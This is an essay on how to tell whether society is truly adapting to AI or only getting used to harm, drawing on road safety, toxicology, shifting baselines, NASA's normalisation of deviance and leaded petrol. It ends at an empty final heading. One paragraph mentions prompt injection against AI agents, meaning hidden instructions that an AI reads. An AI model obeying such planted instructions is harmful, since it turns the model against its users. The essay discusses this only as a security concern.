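# How to Tell Whether Society Is Adapting to AI or Getting Used to Harm

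## What separates adapting to AI from getting used to harm?

Society adapts to artificial intelligence (AI) when people, firms and governments change their behaviour, institutions or tools so that a given amount of AI use does less harm. These harms include fraud with cloned voices, unreliable text, lost skills and lost jobs. Complaints about a new technology often fade after some years, but this does not prove that society has adapted, because people also stop complaining about things that have not improved. Absorbed damage is harm that continues or accumulates while people come to treat it as normal, and without close study it looks much like adaptation. The same difficulty arose with the motor car in Britain, where researchers happened to measure both the harm and some of what families gave up to avoid it.

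### Child deaths on British roads

Around 1990, road accidents in Britain killed about half as many children a year as in 1923, although traffic had grown more than 25-fold, so child deaths per unit of traffic had fallen roughly fifty-fold. The figures come from *Children's Freedom and Safety* (Hillman and Adams, 2023), an article from the early 1990s that went online some thirty years later. On those numbers alone, Britain seems to have adapted to the danger of traffic.

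Hillman and Adams nonetheless call accident statistics a misleading measure of children's safety, based on a survey they repeated. In 1971, Mayer Hillman asked when English children could play in the street, ride a bicycle or go to school alone. John Adams recalls in *The demise of the free-range child* that he and Hillman went back to the same schools in 1990. The share of 7- and 8-year-olds who got to school without an adult had fallen from 80% to 9%. Hillman and Adams name parents' fear of traffic as the main cause.

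Part of the fall in deaths, then, happened because children were kept away from traffic. The Policy Studies Institute's *Children's independent mobility*, a 2013 follow-up to the 1990 survey, reports that between 1971 and 1990 traffic nearly doubled and child deaths on the roads nearly halved, while parents kept children indoors or drove them. Parents spent hours escorting their children, and those who did so by car added to the traffic, which raised the danger for the children still walking.

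The rate per exposure, meaning harmful events divided by the amount of contact with the suspected cause, helps show how much of a fall in harm comes from reduced contact. For child pedestrians, miles walked are a rough measure of exposure. Hewson's *Child Pedestrian Accidents in the UK* reports an analysis of official statistics which found that the average child walked 247 miles in 1985 and 197 in 1992. Over those years, pedestrian deaths fell by 37% relative to the number of children, but by only 24% per mile walked. By rough arithmetic, fewer miles on foot account for somewhere between two-fifths and half of the improvement, and a lower risk per mile accounts for the rest. The margins of error are wide, and Hewson distrusts the measure of walking because travel surveys record journeys and so miss children playing in the street. Exposure may have fallen much further than the survey shows,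 in which case the streets became less safe than the per-mile figure suggests, or it may hardly have changed.

Cars also can't explain all of the lost freedom. Hewson notes that girls switched from walking to car travel more than boys did, which may reflect parents' fear of strangers. Evidence from Germany also casts doubt on any claim that the loss was unavoidable. The 1990 researchers surveyed comparable areas there and found that children had substantially more freedom than in England, despite higher car ownership. Official figures reproduced by Hewson show that Germany's death rate for child pedestrians in 1997 was 0.64 per 100,000, compared with 1.21 in Great Britain. Of the fourteen European countries listed, only Ireland had a higher rate than Britain. Two countries are too few to show what made the difference, but German children seem to have had both more freedom and fewer deaths,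 so fewer deaths did not necessarily require less freedom.

Meanwhile, British officials were announcing that the UK had the best road safety record in Europe. This was nearly true for recorded casualties of all kinds, though Sweden did better. Hewson objects that casualty counts don't measure road danger, and that a government pursuing casualty targets can leave the danger unaddressed. A street may have few casualties because people are too frightened to use it.

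### A definition of adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) has since cited the road example as a success, using the rise and fall of pedestrian collisions in the United Kingdom, along with the rise and fall of smoking, to show that societies typically adapt to new risks over time. The paper defines adaptation to AI as reducing the expected negative impacts of a given level of diffusion, meaning how widely a capability is available and to whom. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or withholding it from the public, falls outside this definition because it changes what AI can do or who can get it. Bernardi and colleagues compare such measures to cutting emissions, and adaptation to adjusting society to the warming that happens anyway.

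Their argument for taking the second job seriously rests largely on falling costs. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups become able to build a given capability, it gets harder to control at the source, and it will reach people who mean harm whatever the leading companies do.

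Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation by where it interrupts the path from the use of an AI system, through an initial harm, to the wider impact. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write deceptive messages tailored to particular employees and so get into a company's systems. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile, as when the company makes its staff's names and contact details difficult to find or the state makes punishment likely. Defence lowers the chance that the messages work once they are sent, through staff training, warnings on suspect emails and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. For instance, if the company has already planted false documents on its servers, a rival state that buys the stolen files cannot rely on them.

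On the roads, a speed limit backed by penalties is avoidance, since it deters dangerous driving. Keeping a seven-year-old indoors technically counts as defence under the scheme, because the cars still drive past but hit fewer children. Both measures reduce collisions at a given level of traffic, so telling them apart requires also counting what the child loses by staying indoors.

The road case raises a problem less with the definition than with how harm is measured. "Negative impacts" is broad enough to include a lost childhood freedom, and Bernardi and colleagues do think in net terms. In a footnote, they imagine people who lose their jobs to AI and receive more in compensation than they used to earn, which would leave them better off, "at least financially". With that qualification, they concede that money may not replace everything a job provided. The road case is a reason to make the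 definition explicitly require counting such losses. On this stricter reading, adaptation means changes in behaviour, institutions or tools that reduce the harm done by a given level of AI use, without equal harm appearing elsewhere.

"Equal" is hard to apply to goods as different as a child's life and a child's walk to school. Many parents would make the trade again, and few people would call them wrong. The clause only rules out a claim of success that leaves out one side of the trade; it doesn't settle whether the trade was worth making.

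Some of the British improvement also meets the stricter test. Bernardi and colleagues attribute the fall in pedestrian deaths partly to speed limits, road safety campaigns and pedestrians' own caution, and the 24% fall in deaths per mile is consistent with roads having become somewhat safer for people still walking. The case for crediting speed limits is stronger for children. Hewson doubts that teaching children road sense did much, because he thinks the move into cars better explains the falling casualties. He also cites research finding that children have accidents because they make mistakes, and better knowledge does not prevent those. He would rather make streets forgiving of mistakes, and slower cars do that for everyone, including children whose families have no car.

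### Harm that leaves present function intact

Surveys can detect lost freedom, but some losses are harder to see because everything still works. Toxicology describes these losses more exactly than AI policy does. The International Programme on Chemical Safety, a joint venture of the World Health Organization and two other United Nations bodies, defines an adverse effect in *Principles and Methods for the Risk Assessment of Chemicals in Food* (2009). It is a change in the form, functioning, growth, development, reproduction or lifespan of an organism, system or population that impairs functional capacity, increases susceptibility to other influences, or causes "an impairment of the capacity to compensate for additional stress".

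Ordinary talk about harm has no counterpart to that third result. Suppose an animal exposed to a chemical eats, moves and breeds as before, but then dies of a mild infection that unexposed animals survive. Under the WHO definition, the chemical had already harmed the animal while it still seemed well.

Toxicologists call the benign alternative an adaptive response. Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data in scientific assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, define it as a response that lets a cell or organism survive in the presence of an agent without impairment of function. They add that an adaptive response pushed outside the normal physiological range may eventually become adverse, and one of their examples is the liver making more enzymes to break down a foreign substance. *ITER Definitions*, a glossary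 by the toxicology group TERA, gives a case where adaptive and non-adaptive changes would look the same under a microscope. When liver cells grow more of the internal membrane on which they process chemicals, the growth counts as adaptive only if that processing makes the chemical less toxic.

Not everyone accepts such a broad definition of harm. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts*, a paper on hormone-disrupting chemicals, compares the IPCS definition with a narrower one from Nohynek and colleagues, who count only pathology or functional impairment. Hardy and colleagues adopt the WHO definition but acknowledge that it is very broad and that it can be difficult to link laboratory measurements to changes in functional capacity. Regulators can usually tell whether the narrow definition applies, but if they wait for illness, they discover a loss of reserve capacity only after that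 capacity was needed.

IPCS wrote its definition for chemicals in food, so it applies to offices, schools and electorates only by analogy, but the analogy helps with the dispute over AI. An accountant might do excellent work with an AI assistant but no longer be able to do it without one. The narrow definition would find nothing wrong with her, but under the broad WHO definition something may be wrong if she ever has to work through an outage or catch the assistant in an error. This would be true even if she could relearn the skill in a few months, since Hardy and colleagues point out that an adverse change can be reversible. The broad definition seems better for AI, provided someone tests whether people have lost the capacity to cope. Without a test, anyone could make that accusation against any convenience, from the calculator onwards.

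A society can suffer the same loss. Bernardi and colleagues call society's capacity to adapt "resilience", and they describe adapting as a repeated cycle of identifying and assessing risks, finding and weighing responses, then carrying out the chosen ones and measuring whether they work. All of this takes people who understand the work that AI has taken over. If the number of such people falls, a society can handle this year's AI harms fairly well while becoming worse at handling the next ones.

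### Four reasons why a harm can fade from view

Suppose complaints about some AI harm halve within two years. At least four things could explain the drop, and more than one may be true at once, as on the British roads.

The harm may really have shrunk. Criminals can use AI to clone a relative's or a manager's voice and ask for an urgent money transfer. If banks delay unusual payments, and families and firms routinely call back on a number they already know, more of these calls fail. Fewer people then lose their savings, even though the criminals have the same tools as before.

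People may instead have lowered their standards. A company's customer-service chatbot might give wrong answers as often as it did at launch, but customers no longer expect right ones, and nobody complains because they assume that's how chatbots are. Younger customers may never have known a help line staffed by people. Ecologists call this last effect shifting baseline syndrome, the tendency of each generation to see the conditions it first encountered as normal.

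A third possibility is that the harm has shifted to other people or to some other good, as it did when fewer children died but children lost freedom. Bernardi and colleagues list public awareness campaigns among the defences against faked videos of politicians. Such a campaign may reduce the number of voters who fall for fakes. But voters who learn to doubt every video will also doubt genuine ones, so a politician caught on camera can dismiss the recording as AI-made. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. The campaign would then have harmed people who need a true recording to be believed, even as it protected voters from fakes.

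Or people may be using up reserves. Suppose a software team lets an AI assistant write and repair most of its code. The product runs well and customers are content. Over a few years, the engineers who understood the older parts of the system leave, and the firm sees no reason to train replacements. There may be nothing to complain about for a long time. Whether the team has adapted or has only been lucky depends on how well its remaining members could handle a system failure while the assistant was down. The firm doesn't know because it has never tested this.

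## Why do people misjudge how much has changed?

A software team that never works without its AI assistant has no measurement of what it has lost. People judging a slow change usually lack one too, so they rely on memory and a sense of what is normal. That sense errs in consistent ways. Studies of fishing, weather and spaceflight show how it can hide a real decline. In laboratory experiments and opinion polls, people make the opposite mistake, seeing a problem persist or worsen when it may not have.

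### Forgetting what used to be normal

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the best-known of these errors in 1995, in "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He argued that fisheries scientists tend to judge a fish stock against its size when their careers began. If the stock shrinks during those careers, the next generation judges it against the smaller size. Each generation notices only its own part of the loss, so a stock can collapse over a century without anyone seeing more than a modest decline.

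People can also lose track of a change within a single life. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "personal amnesia", in which people who lived through a change come to believe that the past was like the present. It calls the loss between generations "generational amnesia", in which older people do not pass on their experience. The paper builds on an earlier classification by Sarah Papworth and others, which also covers change blindness (failing to notice a change) and memory illusion (remembering a change wrongly).

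Official records for the Songhua River at Harbin, in north-eastern China, list 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020, after the water became cleaner and the authorities restocked the river. Someone who knew the river in the 1970s should report a loss, and someone who arrived in 2000 should report that the number of species has nearly doubled. Both would be right about the years they had seen, so it is hard to tell from people's answers alone who is mistaken. Gao and colleagues therefore compared the answers of 1,018 residents with the measurements. People who learned about the environment from television and other media tended to be less accurate. Spending time in nature did not help most people much, though those who took a real interest in it or stayed longer on each visit understood more.

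Knowledge of what work was like before AI could disappear from a company whose staff turns over every few years much faster than knowledge of past large catches disappears from a fishing village. Longtime employees may not be able to correct mistaken beliefs about the past, because people with personal amnesia have forgotten how things used to be and will sincerely give wrong answers.

Papworth and her colleagues insisted in a 2009 paper that anyone who alleges a shifted baseline must first show from independent evidence that conditions really changed, because older people who describe a richer past may be romanticising it. One of the team warned in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) that time can warp both individual and collective memories and that "nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring".

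Much of the later research falls short of that standard. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages perceived the state of their environment. The studies contained 77 measures, most taken from farmers, fishers and others who live off the land or sea. Older people held the higher baseline on 55 measures and younger people on 9, while the other 13 were unclear. If age made no difference, the 64 clear results should split about evenly, and chance would be very unlikely to produce a split of 55 to 9. Some gaps were large. Among Italian fishers, the youngest generation named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did.

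This is good evidence that old and young differ, but weaker evidence that the young are wrong. Soga and Gaston used vote counting, which sorts each measure by direction and ignores its size and statistical significance, so a study of a few dozen people could count as much as a study of thousands. The studies scored an average of 2.0 out of 5 for quality, which they class as moderate. They also suspect that fisheries researchers, whose field gave rise to the idea, may not have published some studies that found no effect of age. On the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish, 22 of 23 clear results went in the expected direction, compared with 24 of 31 on climate.

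The review also did not apply Papworth's test. It included studies that related people's perceptions to their age, whether or not they showed that the environment had changed, and most gave no detailed historical measurements. Soga and Gaston answer that almost all of the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. That makes nostalgia an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but it doesn't show that older people remembered the size of the loss correctly. Many of the studies asked only how much change people had noticed, and a sixty-year-old has had longer to notice change than a twenty-year-old, even if neither has forgotten anything. Every study questioned people at a single point in time, so none could show a person's baseline changing. Shifting baseline syndrome is probably common, but these studies leave its size very uncertain.

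### How quickly people stop remarking on bad weather

A study of American weather tracked change over time without relying on people's memories. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They matched the posts that mentioned weather with temperatures by county and week, then measured how far those temperatures departed from the 1981 to 1990 average for the same county and week of the year.

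People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. But in the coldest quarter of the data, weeks three degrees Celsius colder than the 1980s average no longer drew extra posts once a county had experienced such cold for more than five years. The way the extra posts faded implies that people judge what weather is normal by what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and mostly by the years from two to four.

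This interest might have faded because people had adapted, for instance by heating their homes better, or because they had come to expect the cold while suffering from it as much as before. To separate these explanations, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Cold weeks in cold seasons, and hot weeks in hot and humid places, made these posts more negative. After five to ten years of the same conditions, the posts were still more negative, although people had stopped remarking on the weather.

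This is unusually direct evidence of the difference between adapting and getting used to harm, because the researchers measured attention and harm separately in the same population over the same period. If they had only counted remarks about the weather, the problem would have seemed to have gone away.

The result has limits. The estimates for heat came from a smaller sample than those for cold and were less precise. The effect of heat was also clear only in humid places. When Moore and colleagues included dry places, the effect shrank and the margins of error grew, which they suggest may be partly because air conditioning is widespread in states such as Texas and Arizona. If so, some people may have adapted well, and the study mostly describes those who hadn't. Expressed mood is also a narrow measure of harm, though *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users*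 cites research on suicide rates and emergency visits with similar findings.

Moore and colleagues also projected their moving baseline forward through a century of high emissions. American temperatures rise enormously compared with the climate of 1981 to 2010, but the average year is only slightly warmer than people would expect from the previous few years, and about a quarter of years feel cooler than expected. A harm from AI that grew a little each year could escape notice in the same way. The two-to-eight-year window applies to weather, though, and people may get used to a chatbot's mistakes faster or slower.

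### How organisations come to accept warning signs

A standard can slip even when nobody has forgotten the past. NASA engineers had years of records of damage to the O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters objected to launching because the forecast cold could affect the seals. NASA managers went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

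The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened at NASA in the years before the Challenger disaster the normalisation of deviance. On her account, technical experts repeatedly saw departures from expected performance and reclassified each one as acceptable, so that they gradually "defined risk away". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* attributes this to production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. Vaughan also used the term "structural secrecy", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains as a lack of communication within NASA's layers of administration.

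The same process preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return to Earth. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter that Vaughan largely wrote, notes that foam may have come off on every mission. NASA had stopped treating foam strikes as a serious warning because earlier shuttles had survived them.

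When no disaster follows a warning sign, that is some evidence that the sign is harmless, but the evidence can be much weaker than it feels. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96^24), so a record that long doesn't rule out a risk few people would accept.

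In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He used the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of large language models, especially in agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or running code. Rehberger regards the models as unreliable and untrusted parts of any system, so a company that drops its checks because the agent has behaved well so far is repeating NASA's mistake. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) endorsed the argument. He worried most about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that an AI system will read, and wondered whether anyone would care about the weakness before an attack caused economic harm that made headlines.

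The comparison with the shuttle is imperfect, and in one respect it understates the risk of AI agents. Criminals, unlike cold weather, can choose when to strike, and they may ignore a type of agent until enough companies connect it to something worth stealing. A year without attacks could then reflect the criminals' priorities more than the agent's security. On the other hand, organisations sometimes relax a rule because it was too strict. Rehberger's argument gives a reason to distrust a record without attacks, but someone still has to attack the system deliberately to learn whether it is safe.

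### When skilled people hide a tool's costs

An organisation can also have few visible failures because its staff are working hard to prevent them. David Woods and Sidney Dekker described a sequence that often follows when an organisation introduces powerful but opaque technology into complex work. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) applies it to software companies. The new tool brings new abilities, and managers raise their expectations to match. It also brings new complications, which staff handle through informal workarounds. From a distance everything seems to run smoothly, so nobody funds the extra effort or knows how much depends on it. Eventually a situation arises that the workarounds don't cover, and people reviewing the failure blame human error.

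Allspaw illustrates this with a hypothetical case about AI-written code. Programmers who used to write code now review it, which he considers harder when there is no credible trail of reasoning to follow. They develop private rules, such as never letting the AI touch the code that handles logins. As the volume of code rises, others come to expect that volume, and careful review turns into skimming. When a security flaw gets through, the company concludes that the programmer should have caught it. Allspaw invented all his cases to show how the sequence could unfold, so they aren't evidence of how often it does.

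The workarounds in his example are partly a real adaptation. Allspaw thinks such rules are often the only things keeping a system working, and that failures would be far more common without them. But they take extra effort from the programmers, which the company does not record. A company that measured only how often its software failed would miss that effort, much as British casualty figures missed the hours parents spent escorting their children. The workarounds could also disappear when the experienced staff leave. In another of his examples, newer engineers have had an AI agent from their first day and never build the knowledge that would let them doubt its diagnoses.

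### Seeing more of a problem as it becomes rarer

The errors discussed so far all make people too calm. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports one that can make them too alarmed. The researchers showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while students who kept seeing the original mixture did not.

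The first experiment had only 21 usable participants, but the effect appeared again in later versions, even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer or offered them money to stay consistent. It also appeared with more complicated judgements. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected ambiguous proposals that they would have allowed before.

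Levari and colleagues conclude that people who work to reduce a social problem may fail to notice their own success, because they judge each new case against conditions they have improved. Complaints about AI could persist for the same reason. If companies removed the worst errors from their chatbots, users might start reporting small errors that nobody would have mentioned before. Widening a category is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not count jaywalking as assault just because violent crime has fallen.

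In one of their experiments, the researchers made blue dots more common instead of rarer, and people became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. As a harm spreads, people might therefore stop counting its mildest cases, even if they haven't forgotten anything or decided to tolerate more.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the dot experiments, in which rarity widened the category, with a large body of research on visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. The direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people pick out cancerous blood cells. Staff who check AI output for errors could therefore become either too lax or too strict as errors become rarer, and a manager could not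 tell which from the number of flagged errors alone.

### A decline that seems to begin at birth

People also report decline when asked directly about the past. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) gathered 177 survey questions put to Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morality was changing. On 84% of the questions, a majority said morality had declined. The share who said so did not change significantly over the seventy years, and surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

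Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at survey questions about the present alone, such as whether respondents had recently been mugged or whether most people try to be helpful. If morality had been falling for decades, these answers should have worsened too. Across 107 American questions, the year of the survey explained on average less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. They conclude that the decline is an illusion. They suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers, while bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the present looks worse than the remembered past.

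In one experiment, people rated how kind, honest, nice and good others were at different times, on a scale of one to seven. On average, they gave people in 2021 a 4.27, people in the year the participants were born a 5.13, and people twenty years before that a 5.14. The decline seemed to start around the time participants were born, whatever their age. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) describes a repeat with 533 people that reproduced all four main findings.

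The claim that morality has not declined is less secure. In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that most of the questions about the present cover only the years from 2000 to 2015. In one of the few that go back to the 1970s, the share of Americans who trust others fell from about 45% to about 30%. The statistic that Mastroianni and Gilbert rely on can make a change of that size look small. If trust falls steadily from 45% to 30%, the year still explains only about 0.8% of the variation between individual answers, because in every year some people answer yes and others no.

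Alexander also found the problem of the British roads in a survey question. About as many Americans reported being afraid to walk alone near home in recent years as in the 1960s, although the violent crime rate had risen about two and a half times. He suggests this is partly because many people moved to the suburbs, where they felt as safe as they once had in the city.

He also explains the apparent decline differently. In his account, people learn their morals when they are young, and later generations do worse by those standards because they are trying to live by others. Older people are therefore judging society accurately, but by standards it no longer holds. The birth-year experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from faulty memory, since both predict that respondents will see a decline beginning with their own lives.

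In polls, Americans believed in decline about as widely in 1949 as in 2019, so a majority belief in decline is poor evidence that anything has recently got worse. If most people in 2030 think that AI has made others lazier or less honest, the same habit of seeing decline might explain it, as it may explain some earlier alarms about technology. Answers to more specific questions seem more reliable. Majorities of Americans reported that the treatment of Black people and of people with physical disabilities had improved, and people judged that those they knew personally had become kinder and more honest. But even specific answers can drift if people change their internal standard for rating their own condition, which researchers call response shift.

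Twitter users posted about weather that surprised them, and the surprise wore off within a few years. Poll respondents were asked to compare the present with a past they remembered, and decade after decade they said the present was worse. Spontaneous complaints about AI could therefore fade while most people surveyed still said it was doing harm, and neither result would show whether the harm was growing.

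A steady number of complaints does not show that nothing has changed. Suppose a bank receives a thousand reports of AI-written scam messages every month for two years. The scams may have become rarer while customers began to report milder ones, or more common while customers stopped reporting borderline cases. Levari and colleagues could detect this drift because they had set the colour of every dot themselves. The bank would need a similar reference point, such as a sample of messages from the first month that customers judge again two years later.

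## What did public health learn from harm that passed for normal?

Like the bank, scientists who studied lead in the twentieth century had no sample from the beginning. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and researchers later found lead in everyone they tested. The most influential of them concluded that this was normal and that the human body had adapted to it. Nobody seriously challenged him for about forty years.

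### Lead in everyone

Tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, stopped engines from knocking, but it killed more than a dozen workers in the first plants that made it, and others hallucinated insects. In May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a one-day conference on whether the public was at risk too. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted there that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), treat this as one of the most accurate early warnings.

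Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to investigate the deaths, spoke for the industry. He said the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show an actual hazard, but would not give up something so useful on the basis of opinion. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, points out that this put all the risk on the public, because proving harm would take many years and the companies could keep selling leaded petrol in the meantime.

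A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and it urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service left that to the industry. According to Needleman and Gee, the Ethyl Corporation (which sold the additive) and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of it for the next forty years. Kehoe ran the main laboratory and was also Ethyl's medical director.

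Kehoe first compared workers at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, who handled the additive with workers there who did not. He found lead in the excreta of both groups and concluded that the presence of lead alone was not a sign of poisoning. Critics objected that both groups might have breathed the plant's fumes. Kehoe accepted the point and went to a farming village outside Mexico City to study people who had never been near a factory. He found lead there as well.

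The villagers cooked and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had noticed the pottery but thought it mattered little, because a well-used, greasy glaze releases almost no lead. He believed more came from soil on the villagers' food and fingers. He may have been right, but every household seems to have owned such a dish, so he had no households without one for comparison. Later blood samples from the area contained about 20 micrograms of lead per 100 grams, within the lower third of the American range. Kehoe took this as a sign that modern life had added little lead. American officials now treat a child's blood lead as elevated at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, a nearly equivalent unit, so the population he considered natural had almost six times that level.

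Kehoe also measured how much lead healthy men took in and excreted, and found the amounts about equal. In an April 1965 letter, reprinted in Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998), he wrote that humans had changed the mineral content of their own bodies, and asked whether the body's mechanisms were flexible enough to cope. "It appears, in the case of lead, that they are," he answered. This was a claim of adaptation in almost the sense used here, but Kehoe's evidence was that everybody had lead in their bodies, that most of it passed through, and that ordinary people showed no obvious symptoms. None of this showed whether lead was causing subtler harm.

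### Typical and natural levels

Kehoe's letter was a referee's report on a paper by Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Patterson had come to the subject by accident in the 1950s, while working out the age of the Earth from the lead isotopes (forms of lead with different atomic weights) in meteorites. The samples held so little lead that traces from the air and his chemicals ruined the measurements, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified his own chemicals. Needleman argues that Kehoe could not have seen what Patterson then saw, because lead in Kehoe's instruments and laboratory air had raised even his lowest readings.

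Using clean methods, Patterson and his collaborators found that lead concentrations in the Pacific were highest near the surface and dropped quickly with depth. They also collected snow high on Mount Lassen in northern California. According to a later Caltech account, the isotopes in the snow's lead matched those in Los Angeles air and San Diego petrol, but not those in prehistoric sea-floor sediment.

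Patterson still needed to know how much lead a person would carry in an uncontaminated world. In 1965 he had no such person to measure, so he reasoned from other metals. Plants take up calcium from soil but exclude most of the heavier barium, and the animals that eat them exclude more. In *Lead Pollution*, an essay from the late 1960s, Patterson explains that he assumed lead would behave similarly. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead. He estimated that the ratio would be about 12,000 in clean plants and 500,000 in clean mammals. An adult body contains roughly a kilogram of calcium, so at the mammal ratio it would contain 2 milligrams of lead. The average American carried a few hundred milligrams, about 100 times as much.

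Patterson proposed that scientists call common lead levels "typical" and keep "natural" for levels from before human contamination. The distinction mattered because the same measurement could look reassuring or alarming, depending on the comparison. City air in the 1960s contained over 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, which was about a hundredth of the concentration Kehoe considered safe and about 2,000 times the concentration Patterson estimated for pre-industrial air.

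He later found a record of the past in ice that did not depend on analogy. Lead in layers of Greenland snow was 25 times its natural level when the Industrial Revolution began and 150 times by about 1940, and it then tripled in two decades. Even pre-industrial air was a poor baseline, since lead in European glacier ice fell to undetectable levels only between 1349 and 1353, when the Black Death halted mining, according to BuzzFeed News' *We Have Been Lead Poisoning Ourselves For 2000 Years, Glacier Ice Shows*. Estimates of how much more lead the modern body contains than the natural one have grown since 1965. Needleman and Gee give a factor of 600, and Lanphear, Navas-Acien and Bellinger (2024), in *Lead Poisoning*, give 1,000 for bone. The exact factor is uncertain, but even the smallest of these figures rules out Kehoe's claim that typical levels were natural.

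Kehoe recommended publishing Patterson's paper to expose its faults. One of his objections was reasonable, though: the important question was whether the body could handle that much lead, and Patterson had shown only that the amount was unnatural. Patterson suspected that the average American was suffering from "severe chronic lead insult", but he had not measured any injury.

Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart in June 1966, before a Senate subcommittee on pollution chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, despite the growth in traffic. Needleman explains that a larger share of the early samples came from industrial sites, which may account for the whole decline. Patterson pointed out that a separate national network had recorded rising lead levels in the city.

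Muskie also asked whether small doses could do a different kind of damage from classical poisoning. Patterson replied that the body responds to a poison along a continuum, with no point at which a response suddenly begins. Industry had judged the danger by counting deaths and severe brain damage, and doctors had long thought of poisoning in the same way. Hernberg (2000), in *Lead Poisoning in a Historical Perspective*, writes that the concept stayed strictly clinical until the second half of the twentieth century. The World Health Organization's broad definition of an adverse effect includes a lost capacity to cope with stress, so it leaves room for the kind of damage Muskie asked about.

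### Causes that everyone shares

Kehoe's trouble with comparison groups was an instance of a more general problem. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that studies comparing the sick with the healthy can't detect a cause to which everyone in the population is equally exposed. They find only what makes some people more susceptible than others.

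To see how this happens, suppose that half the population has an inherited weakness to an illness. Each year the illness strikes 3 in 1,000 people with the weakness and 1 in 1,000 people without it. Breathing a certain fume multiplies anyone's risk by ten. Three towns differ only in how many residents breathe the fume.

| | Nobody breathes the fume | Half do | Everyone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 among the exposed | none exposed | 20 | 20 |
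| Cases per 1,000 among the unexposed | 2 | 2 | none unexposed |
| Cases per 1,000 in the whole town | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Risk of the exposed compared with the unexposed | no comparison possible | 10 times | no comparison possible |
| Risk with the inherited weakness compared with no weakness | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times |

In the third town the fume causes 18 of every 20 cases. Someone who studied only that town would correctly find that the weakness triples the risk, and would probably conclude that the illness was hereditary. Rose argued similarly that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease. He also gave a possible real example. Soft drinking water may raise deaths from heart disease, but all the water in Scotland is soft, and Scottish towns show no link. The link appears only when researchers include the rest of the United Kingdom.

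Comparing whole populations can mislead because real towns differ in wealth, diet and age as well as in their air, and the people who fall ill in a polluted town may not be the ones who breathed the most fumes. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001), notes that epidemiologists distrust such comparisons for these reasons and would accept them reluctantly where exposure doesn't vary within a population.

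Marmot's figures also show why it is a mistake to dismiss a cause, as people often do, because it explains little of the variation between individuals. In a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in death from lung cancer, because most smokers do not die of it. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Scott Alexander's objection to the research on moral decline concerned a statistic of the same type.

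A firm where every employee uses the same AI assistant resembles the third town. If the assistant weakened everyone's judgement equally, comparing employees would show only that the experienced or talented ones did better.

### Harm that arrives decades later

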